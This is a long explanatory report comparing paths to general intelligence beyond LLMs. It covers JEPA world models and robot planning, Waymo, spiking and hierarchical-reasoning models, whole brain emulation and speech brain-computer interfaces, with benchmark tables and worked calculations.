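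According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun considers such systems controllable because they are built so that they can only accomplish the goals people give them. That seems too strong. The planner minimises a predicted distance to an encoding of the goal, so it can fail if the prediction is wrong or the encoding leaves out something important. If the goal is a picture of a cup on a plate, it also doesn't specify that the robot should avoid knocking over the glass next to it.

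### From V-JEPA 2 to RoboJEPA

Meta trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then its action predictor on under 62 hours of robot video. Meta then tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Octo, the comparison model, learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
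| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are averages over ten trials in each laboratory, so the true rate behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. People also helped with picking and placing by supplying two pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Even so, 62 hours is very little robot data, and the result is good evidence that models can learn something useful about moving objects from video.

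Longer tasks are harder because there are more possible plans to consider and prediction errors add up. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has ten one-step plans but 10 billion ten-step plans. In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* described results in this area as "promising yet still limited".

The strongest results came in October. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot and trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave a real arm a single picture of the final goal. For context, they also tested two models that follow written instructions, π0-FAST and π0.5:

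| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

RoboJEPA did much better on the two simpler tasks and worse on the one that most resembles a household chore. Its 27% doesn't mean it is worse than V-JEPA 2, which scored 80% with the help of the intermediate pictures. The comparison with the other two models is also unfair, because they received their goals in words and were trained differently. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because "lift" is rare in the robot data used to fine-tune it.

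They also found that RoboJEPA follows a scaling law, as LLMs do. A formula fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger models. In simulation, models could move the arm after about 10^20 training operations, reach around an obstacle after about 10^21 and push an object towards a target after about 10^22. Performance on the obstacle task improved predictably only when the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

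More computing power alone may not improve RoboJEPA much, though there is plenty of room to increase it. The largest run used about a sixth of the computation DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, or 9.5 × 10^22 operations. By the formula for real-robot video, a run of that size would have an error of about 0.223, of which 0.218 would remain however long Meta trained. Predicting further ahead lowered this minimum error, so it isn't fixed, but Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models have little left to gain from their current data and training method.

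*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) stacks several JEPAs to make long plans easier. Each JEPA predicts further ahead and in less detail than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and the first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a three-level version raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation to plan. The upper levels retained the robot's location but lost the exact position of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

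Losing detail can be harmful. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the upper levels lost track of an object that jumped to a new place at random. That object was only a distraction, but on a road the least predictable object may be a child. They found little of this filtering in tasks where a robot handles objects, because everything in those tasks moves at similar speeds. On real robot video, they only checked plans against recordings, and no physical robot carried the plans out.

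### What have the world-model companies shown?

LeCun's company, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence), announced in *Official launch* (2026) that it had raised $1.03 billion. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment. Alexandre LeBrun, its chief executive, warned that AMI was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't release a product in three months. AMI's only named early partner is Nabla, a digital health company.

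So far AMI has mostly produced research. H-JEPA, whose authors all list AMI as an affiliation, came out with its code in October. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also presents RoboJEPA as part of AMI's work, but the RoboJEPA paper credits Meta. Mahmoud Assran, one of that paper's senior authors, has since joined AMI, bringing some of the expertise behind RoboJEPA.

AMI has not shown a product, or a robot that can do a useful range of chores. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's head of world models, said at a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans publicly. The lack of a product is weak evidence against the approach, since AMI's funding was announced only nine months ago. But supporters of JEPA can't yet point to anything comparable to the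 freelance projects and proofs that LLMs have completed.

World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, has also raised about $1 billion. It turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes made of millions of tiny particles called Gaussian splats. The company has demonstrated its Marble platform in games, film effects and robotics. Splats record how a place looks from different angles, but don't by themselves predict what would happen if someone pushed a chair. The term "world model" therefore covers products that have little in common with the planner LeCun wants to build.

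### Robots that run on language models

The main alternative to planning with a world model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, such as π0.5. It takes camera images and an instruction like "put the cup on the plate" and outputs movements directly. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which is an LLM that also accepts images, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

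Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 shows how close an embodied AI model can be to an ordinary LLM. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand goes to the left, into 256 numbered steps. The model predicted the correct step's number as a token, just as it would predict a word. Newer designs often attach a separate network that produces smoother movements.

Learning from the web first helped RT-2 control robots. It succeeded 62% of the time on objects, backgrounds and instructions that weren't in the robot data, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier model that had learned mainly from robot data. Knowledge from text and pictures therefore carries over to physical action, although RT-2 was also much larger, which may explain some of the gain.

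Companies are building on this approach. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reports that Gemini will work with Boston Dynamics' robots and that Nvidia has released Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter VLA model for driving. Pu Muming, a prominent Chinese neuroscientist quoted by CSET, expects robots with advanced embodied AI to be the most active field of the next five to ten years and says an LLM can serve as a robot's brain.

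JEPA researchers are also combining the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes VLA-JEPA, which adds a world model to a VLA model's pretraining, and JEPA-VLA, which feeds encodings from a video JEPA into an existing VLA model. Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos. Assran and colleagues suggest using language models so that people can state goals in words instead of pictures.

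This evidence fits the component reading much better than the idea of abandoning LLMs entirely. The language model interprets the request, and another component predicts or controls the physical details. Supporters of the extended reading could also count RT-2 as a success, since it is a language model whose vocabulary includes movements.

### Does a body deliver what its advocates expect?

CSET lists five theoretical advantages of embodied AI: it should hallucinate less, pick up social and emotional intelligence from people, have almost unlimited data, get better at handling its surroundings as it learns, and share what it learns with other machines.

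A robot can catch some of its mistakes by looking at the result of each action. If V-JEPA 2 wrongly predicts that the gripper will reach the cup, the next camera image shows the gap and the robot plans again. This works only for mistakes about things the robot can see, so it wouldn't help a model that gets a stranger's birthday wrong. A model can also misinterpret a camera image. V-JEPA 2 sometimes misjudged the direction of the robot's movements because it had to work out the robot's position from an image that often didn't show the robot's base.

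There is less evidence for social learning. The data behind V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA's robot skills mostly shows arms moving objects and includes few encounters that would teach a model about people. CSET describes Xialan S02, a humanoid robot for offices and malls that reportedly recognises emotions from lip movements. Its buyers choose which company's LLM runs it, so some of its social ability was presumably learned from text.

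The world contains almost unlimited data, but robots have recorded very little of it. RoboJEPA's 23 datasets include 6,692 hours of robot action, less than half the time that the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. To record more, someone has to buy, operate and repair robots, whereas the text that LLM developers needed was already on the internet. Roboticists therefore want world models that can generate cheap practice data, as This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* explains.

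Simulated practice is useful only if it resembles reality, and small differences can matter. Suppose a robot learns in simulation to push a block so that it slides to a mark. A block released at speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ measures friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre a second, it slides 10.2 cm if μ is 0.5, but 12.7 cm if the real table is slightly smoother and μ is 0.4. A robot that was perfect in simulation would miss the mark by 2.5 cm. Engineers often vary the friction, lighting and weights at random during training so that the robot learns to handle a range of conditions. This is harder for soft objects, crowded rooms and people, because engineers don't know how to model some of the properties they would need to vary.

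The robots in these experiments didn't improve as they worked either. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA had fixed parameters while they controlled the arms, like an LLM after release. A robot that kept learning would face the same problem of forgetting.

Machines can share what they learn, but LLM developers can copy a model to millions of users just as easily, so sharing is an advantage over people rather than over LLMs. Sharing is also harder between robots with different bodies. The robots in RoboJEPA's data used 26 different action formats, and the model needed separate input layers to translate them. The best argument for a body is that physical skills need physical data, which matters a great deal if AGI must include such skills. There is little evidence yet that having a body improves the rest of intelligence.

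### Has Waymo solved self-driving?

At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun argued that AI is still missing something big because no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). LeCun is right about the amount of practice. Twenty hours at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles on roads by then, and billions more in simulation, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Its road miles alone are over 300,000 times the teenager's. But the comparison leaves out the teenager's earlier learning, about 100,000 waking hours of seeing how objects and people behave, and the fact that the teenager is still a riskier driver than most adults.

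A system that learns slowly can still come to drive well. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, reported by Fortune, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars go, but the difference is large and the distance is long. Waymo has largely solved driving if "solved" means carrying passengers more safely than people do within a chosen area.

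Waymo has not built a car that can drive anywhere. It operated in ten cities in February, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Before California barred its cars from freeways in November, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No collisions or injuries resulted, but almost any human driver would have understood what the police wanted. Because Waymo's cars share the same software, they also share its faults. By the end of November, the company had also issued two recalls, one of them for a problem it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

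Waymo's success doesn't clearly favour LeCun's kind of world model over its rivals. The simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a generative model. It produces artificial camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, for example by adding snow to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have begun to apply JEPA to driving too, in papers such as *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), but Waymo already has a commercial service. Its engineers use the generative model to prepare the driving software before a trip, so it matters much less if a prediction takes minutes. A car that had to predict the results of each possible turn while moving would need a much faster model, and JEPA's speed could be an advantage.

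## What do brain-inspired approaches change, and how well do they work?

World models and robots change what an AI learns from. Brain-inspired AI changes the machine itself, by deliberately copying some feature of the nervous system. Projects with this label can have very little in common, because they copy different things:

| What developers borrow | Example | What they hope to gain |
|---|---|---|
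| Structure | Two networks that run at different speeds | Better reasoning from a small model |
| Learning rule | Connections that change with the timing of signals | Learning that never has to stop |
| Signalling | Neurons that send brief pulses instead of numbers | Lower energy use |
| Hardware | Chips that compute only when a pulse arrives | Lower energy use |
| The whole brain | A neuron-by-neuron copy in software | General intelligence, by copying a brain that has it |

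A project that borrows only the brain's method of signalling may produce a cheaper LLM, while a faithful copy of a human brain would not be based on LLMs at all.

### What does AI already owe to neuroscience?

The usual argument for copying the brain is partly historical. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) calls the brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and a rich source of new algorithms. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a good test of this argument because it combined the two techniques that people most often credit to neuroscience, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning.

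Convolutional networks are based on a finding from experiments on cats, reported by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959, that some cells in the visual cortex respond to light in one small region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this idea in 1980, and Yann LeCun's team developed the first practical version in 1989. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over a whole image. A 3-by-3-pixel filter has nine weights no matter how many positions it covers, while separate filters for 10,000 positions would need 90,000.

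But the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found responded to regions of different shapes, and some regions were more than twice as wide as others. The large saving in weights therefore comes from assuming, contrary to the biology, that the cells are copies of one another.

The debt in reinforcement learning is also looser than it looks. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto studied how animals learn as well as how machines could, and their best-known method is temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, it updates an estimate V of how well things are going:

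V(now) ← V(now) + α × (reward + V(next) − V(now))

In temporal-difference learning, a program corrects each prediction using the next one. Suppose it gives itself a 50% chance of winning a game, and a 60% chance one move later. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 51% without waiting for the game to end. AlphaGo used related methods that do wait for the final result. Sutton and Barto published accounts of animal learning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same animal data. Only the 1990 account used temporal differences, because Sutton had since worked out the method by analysing the problem. Evidence that dopamine neurons signal a similar prediction error came later in the 1990s.

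In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. That seems right for both of AlphaGo's main techniques. The record is also selective, because people remember the borrowed ideas that worked and don't count the ones that failed. The record supports testing broad ideas from neuroscience, but it gives little reason to think that a design will be more intelligent just because it is more like a brain.

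### How do spiking networks compute?

In an ordinary neural network, each neuron passes on a number, such as 0.73, every time the network runs. Most real neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes and are silent in between. Spiking neural networks imitate this, usually with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give an equation for it that simplifies to this when the neuron's voltage returns to zero after each spike:

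v(t+1) = λ × (1 − s(t)) × v(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the voltage, x is the input, and λ is the share of the voltage that remains after some has leaked away. The spike signal s is 1 if the voltage has reached a threshold and 0 if it hasn't. With a threshold of 1, λ = 0.8 and a steady input of 0.4, the neuron behaves like this:

| Step | Voltage left from the last step | New input | Voltage | Spike? |
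|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.72 | No |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.98 | No |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 1.18 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No |

The neuron fires on every fourth step. An input of 0.6 would make it fire on every second step. An input of 0.15 would never make it fire, because the leak would keep the voltage from rising above 0.75. The neuron's firing rate therefore reflects the strength of its input, except that weak inputs don't make it fire at all.

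Some spiking networks also copy a learning rule from biology, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly after. A common formula for the strengthening is:

change = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the time between the two spikes. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the connection by 0.61%, and a gap of 40 milliseconds strengthens it by only 0.14%. The rule needs no information from elsewhere in the network, so a chip could apply it all the time, which makes it attractive for continual learning.

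However, the rule can strengthen a connection even when the network gives the wrong answer, such as mistaking a cat for a dog. Researchers can add a reward signal, but a single reward for the whole network provides very little information about which of a billion connections to change.

Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. This is hard with spikes because a neuron either fires or doesn't. In the example above, when the input rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the first spike jumps from the fourth step to the third. Raising the input further to 0.55 doesn't change when the neuron first fires, so the calculation gives no indication of which way to adjust it. Developers often get round this by treating the jump as a smooth slope during training, which makes the adjustments approximate.

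These problems get worse in larger networks. Each step depends on the one before, so GPUs, the chips that run most AI training, can't process all the steps at once. Pan and colleagues add that a fixed threshold can leave many neurons silent and others firing far too much.

### What do neuromorphic chips save?

A GPU runs on a fixed clock and normally multiplies every input by its weight, even when the input is zero. A neuromorphic chip, whose hardware imitates the brain, computes only when a spike arrives. Spikes also have a fixed size, so the chip can add the weight instead of multiplying. According to figures that Pan and colleagues cite for an older generation of chips, multiplying and adding takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 16-bit numbers and 0.23 with 8-bit numbers, while an 8-bit addition alone takes about 0.03.

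These chips save the most energy when their input rarely changes. An event camera, for example, sends a signal only from pixels whose brightness changes. When it is pointed at an empty corridor, it sends almost nothing, and a neuromorphic chip connected to it can stay nearly idle until somebody walks past. Battery-powered sensors and small drones are good uses for these chips for the same reason. A data centre that runs a chatbot has almost the opposite workload, because its operators try to keep every chip busy by serving many people at once.

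A neuromorphic chip uses less energy than a GPU to run the same spiking network, but it doesn't make the network more capable, since both produce the same answers. If such chips became cheap and powerful enough for large models, LLM developers could use them too.

### Is SpikingBrain an alternative to LLMs?

The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain in September 2025. It built the system by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, into two models rather than training from scratch. One has 7 billion parameters, and the other has 76 billion, of which it uses about 12 billion for each token. The developers trored both on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, partly to show that they could do without Nvidia.

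SpikingBrain's developers worked mainly on replacing Qwen's attention mechanism. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 500 billion comparisons per layer for a text of a million tokens. In the smaller SpikingBrain model, half the layers compare each token with only about 4,000 preceding tokens, which reduces the total to about 4 billion comparisons per layer. The other half compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. The developers reused Qwen's weights and continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens to adapt the model to the change.

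The spikes came last. The method turns each number x inside the model into a spike count:

count = x / threshold, rounded to the nearest whole number

The threshold is the average size of the numbers divided by a constant, k. If the numbers are 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 2.4, their average size is 0.8. With k = 2 the threshold is 0.4, and the counts are 0, −1, 1 and 6. A neuromorphic chip could then receive each count as a short series of spikes.

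This version has no leak, and on a GPU it has no sequence of time steps either. This makes it very close to quantisation, the common practice of rounding a model's numbers to save memory and energy. For the smaller model, this stage took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

The smaller model scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5. The larger one scored 74%, almost the same as Qwen. Adding the spikes lowered average scores by about another 2%. Pan and colleagues report that the conversion used less than 2% of the data that developers typically need to train a comparable model from scratch, but SpikingBrain also benefited from the 18 trillion tokens already used to train Qwen.

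With an input of a million tokens, the smaller model produced its first token 26.5 times faster than Qwen. The paper's headline speed-up of more than 100 times at 4 million tokens is an extrapolation, because the developers couldn't run Qwen on an input that long. At 128,000 tokens, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.75 times, depending on the software. These gains come from the new attention mechanism rather than the spikes, which GPUs can't exploit. Several other developers use similar attention in models they don't describe as brain-inspired.

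The spikes are supposed to save energy. Pan and colleagues count an average of 1.13 spikes per number, which gives about 0.034 picojoules per operation, or 85% less than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. They say this assumes ideal hardware. It also leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory. Only 18.4% of the model's channels are silent at any moment, so a chip could skip only that share of the fetches. If arithmetic and fetching each used half the energy, the total saving would be about 52%.

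A later simulation by Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, came close to that. They simulated a neuromorphic chip for their new model and found that it used 46% to 48% less power than an 8-bit version. Serving several people at once would probably reduce the saving, because a chip can skip a weight only when the channel is silent for all of them. For two people, that would happen about 3% of the time if their channels fell silent independently.

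SpikingBrain2.0 has 5 billion parameters and started from a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B. It kept more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's average score on general tests. Converting the text model and a second version that handles images took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours in total. At 4 million tokens, the developers measured SpikingBrain2.0 running ten times as fast as Qwen3-4B. That is far less than the earlier hundredfold speed-up, which was extrapolated, although the two comparisons used different models.

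SpikingBrain is therefore a more efficient LLM rather than an alternative to LLMs. It still predicts the next token, its knowledge comes mostly from Qwen's training, and the spike method doesn't let it keep learning after release. If LLMs lack something essential for general intelligence, adding spikes doesn't provide it. More efficient processing of long texts could still help agents, which often have to read a lot before they act.

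### Do fast and slow networks reason better?

In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a bolder claim for brain-like structure. Its model, HRM, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, is based on the idea that higher regions of the brain work slowly and guide faster, lower ones. HRM has two small networks. The fast one updates its state several times while the slow one's state stays fixed. The slow one then updates once using the result, which gives the fast one a new starting point. After a few of these cycles, the model produces a complete answer, such as a whole grid. It can then stop or repeat the process to refine the answer, up to 16 times.

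HRM has only 27 million parameters, and it learned from about 1,000 puzzles instead of the internet. It scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, François Chollet's test with coloured grids, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, then checked the result. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version and 2% on the harder second version. The first score is impressive for such a small model, but the brain-inspired structure contributed little to it. When the analysts replaced the two networks with an ordinary, untuned transformer of the same size, it scored within about five points of HRM.

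The repeated refinement mattered much more. One round raised the score by 13 points, and the score doubled between one loop and eight. Refinement helped mainly during training. A model trained with 16 loops scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single loop, even when both had only one attempt at the test.

HRM also has to train on the solved examples that come with the test puzzles, which an LLM doesn't need to do. This isn't cheating, because the test answers stay hidden. During the test, HRM receives a new grid and a label for the puzzle but not the examples, so it relies on what it learned about that label in training. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the test puzzles, without 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. HRM's need for retraining on each unfamiliar puzzle is a serious limitation in a test of general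 intelligence, whereas an LLM can read the new examples in its context window.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then dropped the biology altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), developed at Samsung, has a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and improves each in turn. TRM scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. Tests on very hard Sudokus show which changes helped:

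| Model | Hard Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The shortcut adjusts the parameters as if only the last step of each network had affected the answer. It saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also defended it as closer to how a brain could learn. TRM's score rose by about 31 points without the shortcut. The more biological version therefore did worse in both comparisons, though using separate networks lowered the score only slightly.

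The idea of different speeds has returned in a simpler form. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merge the notes and the draft answer into one state, which they update with this rule:

new state = (1 − a) × old state + a × network output

This is much like the leak in a spiking neuron, without the spike. Some parts of the state have a = 1 and hold only the latest output, while the slowest have a = 1/49 and change gradually. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. It scored about 50% on the first version of ARC-AGI, 5.4 points above TRM's published score, and beat TRM's published score on the second version by half a point. Another successor, which Glass and colleagues cite, solves 99.9% of the hard Sudokus.

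These small models still score far below Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 85% on the second version. Refinement also works with LLMs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) reports that a system using Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop scored 54% in December 2025.

Sapient has since built a language model with HRM's structure, and this gives the brain-inspired design its best evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model with a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of questions and answers for about $1,500. It was competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had used roughly 100 to 900 times as many tokens. The researchers also added their changes to an ordinary transformer one at a time, with the same amount of training computation for each version:

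| Version | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Learns to predict only the answers, not the questions | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Also lets attention run in both directions within the question | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Also uses HRM's fast and slow networks | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The brain-inspired structure accounts for 7.6 of the 20 points gained on MMLU, and the other two changes, which are unrelated to the brain, account for the rest. HRM-Text has a smaller advantage over the larger transformers that Wang and colleagues trained with about the same computation. The best of these scored 56.7% on MMLU, four points below HRM-Text. In this setting, two separate networks also did better than TRM's single network, which became unstable at a billion parameters. This is the reverse of the Sudoku result, but this finding comes from the company that invented HRM.

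HRM-Text is relevant to the complaint that LLMs need far too much data. Its 40 billion training tokens are about 75 times what a keen reader has come across by the age of 20, rather than nearly 40,000 times. But it was trained only on questions and answers, which may have prepared it unusually well for tests in that format. Its scores are also good only for a small model and far below those of the leading models, and Wang and colleagues have not shown that the advantage holds at a much larger scale.

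### How close is anyone to copying a whole brain?

Whole brain emulation would copy everything that matters in the brain, so researchers wouldn't have to choose which features to borrow. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation, and if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

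The first requirement is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Researchers preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Animal | What researchers had mapped by late 2025 |
|---|---|
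| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | A complete female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | Images of several whole brains, with tracing and corrections under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with only 104 neurons fully checked |

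The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain, so a complete map would need about 1.4 million samples of that size. Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues mention would reduce this 128-fold, to 16 to 22 million drives.

Money is a bigger obstacle. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The cost per neuron would have to fall about another hundredfold to bring the total under $100 billion. That could happen, because AI now does much of the tracing and keeps improving.

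A perfect wiring map would still leave out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Electron microscope images contain little information about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors receive them, or how easily the neuron fires. The spiking neuron described earlier never fires on an input of 0.15 when λ = 0.8, but with the same wiring and input it fires every 11 steps when λ = 0.9, because less of the voltage leaks away. An emulation may also need the hormones and other chemicals that alter whole circuits at once, and the rules by which connections change as an animal learns. Nobody yet knows which of these details it could safely omit.

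The roundworm is the clearest example of how hard it is to reproduce an animal's behaviour from its wiring. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986, yet the best models still reproduce only particular behaviours. Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Models based on its connectome have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. Wiring therefore reveals a good deal about function, though not everything, at least in small brains.

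Computing power is less of a problem for brain simulation than the lack of brain measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take about 100 trillion operations a second, which a single modern GPU can manage, although the 1 to 2 terabytes of data wouldn't fit in its memory. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, which shows that hardware can handle the scale. But these simulations don't reproduce any person's brain, because nobody has the measurements needed.

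To get those measurements, researchers have to record living neurons as well as map dead ones. Even in small animals, nobody has recorded more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch every spike. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. In people, researchers can record individual neurons only in clinical settings and in very small areas of the brain.

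## Could brain-computer interfaces lead to general intelligence?

Some of the clinical recordings of human neurons come from brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that connect the brain to a computer by reading its signals or sending signals to it. Engineers designed most BCIs for people who can't move or speak. Some entrepreneurs and Chinese researchers also want to use BCIs to combine human and machine intelligence, so that general intelligence wouldn't have to come from a machine alone.

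### From electrode to spoken word

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, used at home for 19 months. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to speak, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these signals into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and software can read them aloud in an imitation of his old voice.

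The language model corrects many of the errors made by the network that decodes brain signals. Suppose the network gives "bear" a probability of 60% and "pear" 40%. If the language model rates "pear" 20 times as likely as "bear" after "I ate a ripe", combining the two raises the probability of "pear" to about 93%. In a 2023 system that *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reviews, the network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. At that rate, only 42% of four-phoneme words would come out right if the errors were independent. With the language model, the system got 76% of words right. The decoder in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used no outside language model, but it got nearly a quarter of characters wrong.

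However, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that the language model can outweigh the evidence from the brain and produce a fluent sentence that the person didn't mean. Card's participant rated one decoded sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct".

### Where the sensors go

| Type | Position | Surgery | Signal |
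|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp (EEG) | On the skin | None | Blurred activity of very many neurons |
| Endovascular | In a blood vessel near the cortex | Through a vein, without opening the skull | Weaker and less precise than electrodes on or in the brain |
| Surface (ECoG) | On the brain or its outer covering | Through the skull | Activity of groups of neurons over a wide area |
| Penetrating | In the cortex | Through the skull and into brain tissue | Individual neurons in a very small area |

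In *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study for CSET, the neurotechnology specialist Jennifer Wang compares scalp recording to "listening to a concert through walls". Her co-author Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist, says older scalp methods extracted at most tens of bits a minute. Newer analysis has raised that rate at least tenfold, but implants can still extract far more.

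Claims that a scalp device turned thoughts into text need careful reading because the text may be an exact transcription, a reconstruction of the general meaning or just a choice from a list of candidates (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*).

Electrodes that penetrate the brain displace tissue, and their signals tend to get worse over the years. Electrodes implanted on the brain's surface can be very stable. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reports that a man with ALS used such an implant to give spoken commands with about 91% accuracy for three months without recalibration, though he had only six commands.

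### What can the best systems do?

Speech is the most advanced use. The 2023 results below come from the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, and each row describes a single participant:

| System | Words a minute | Words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes, 2023 | 62 | 76% |
| Surface electrodes, 2023 | 78 | 75% |
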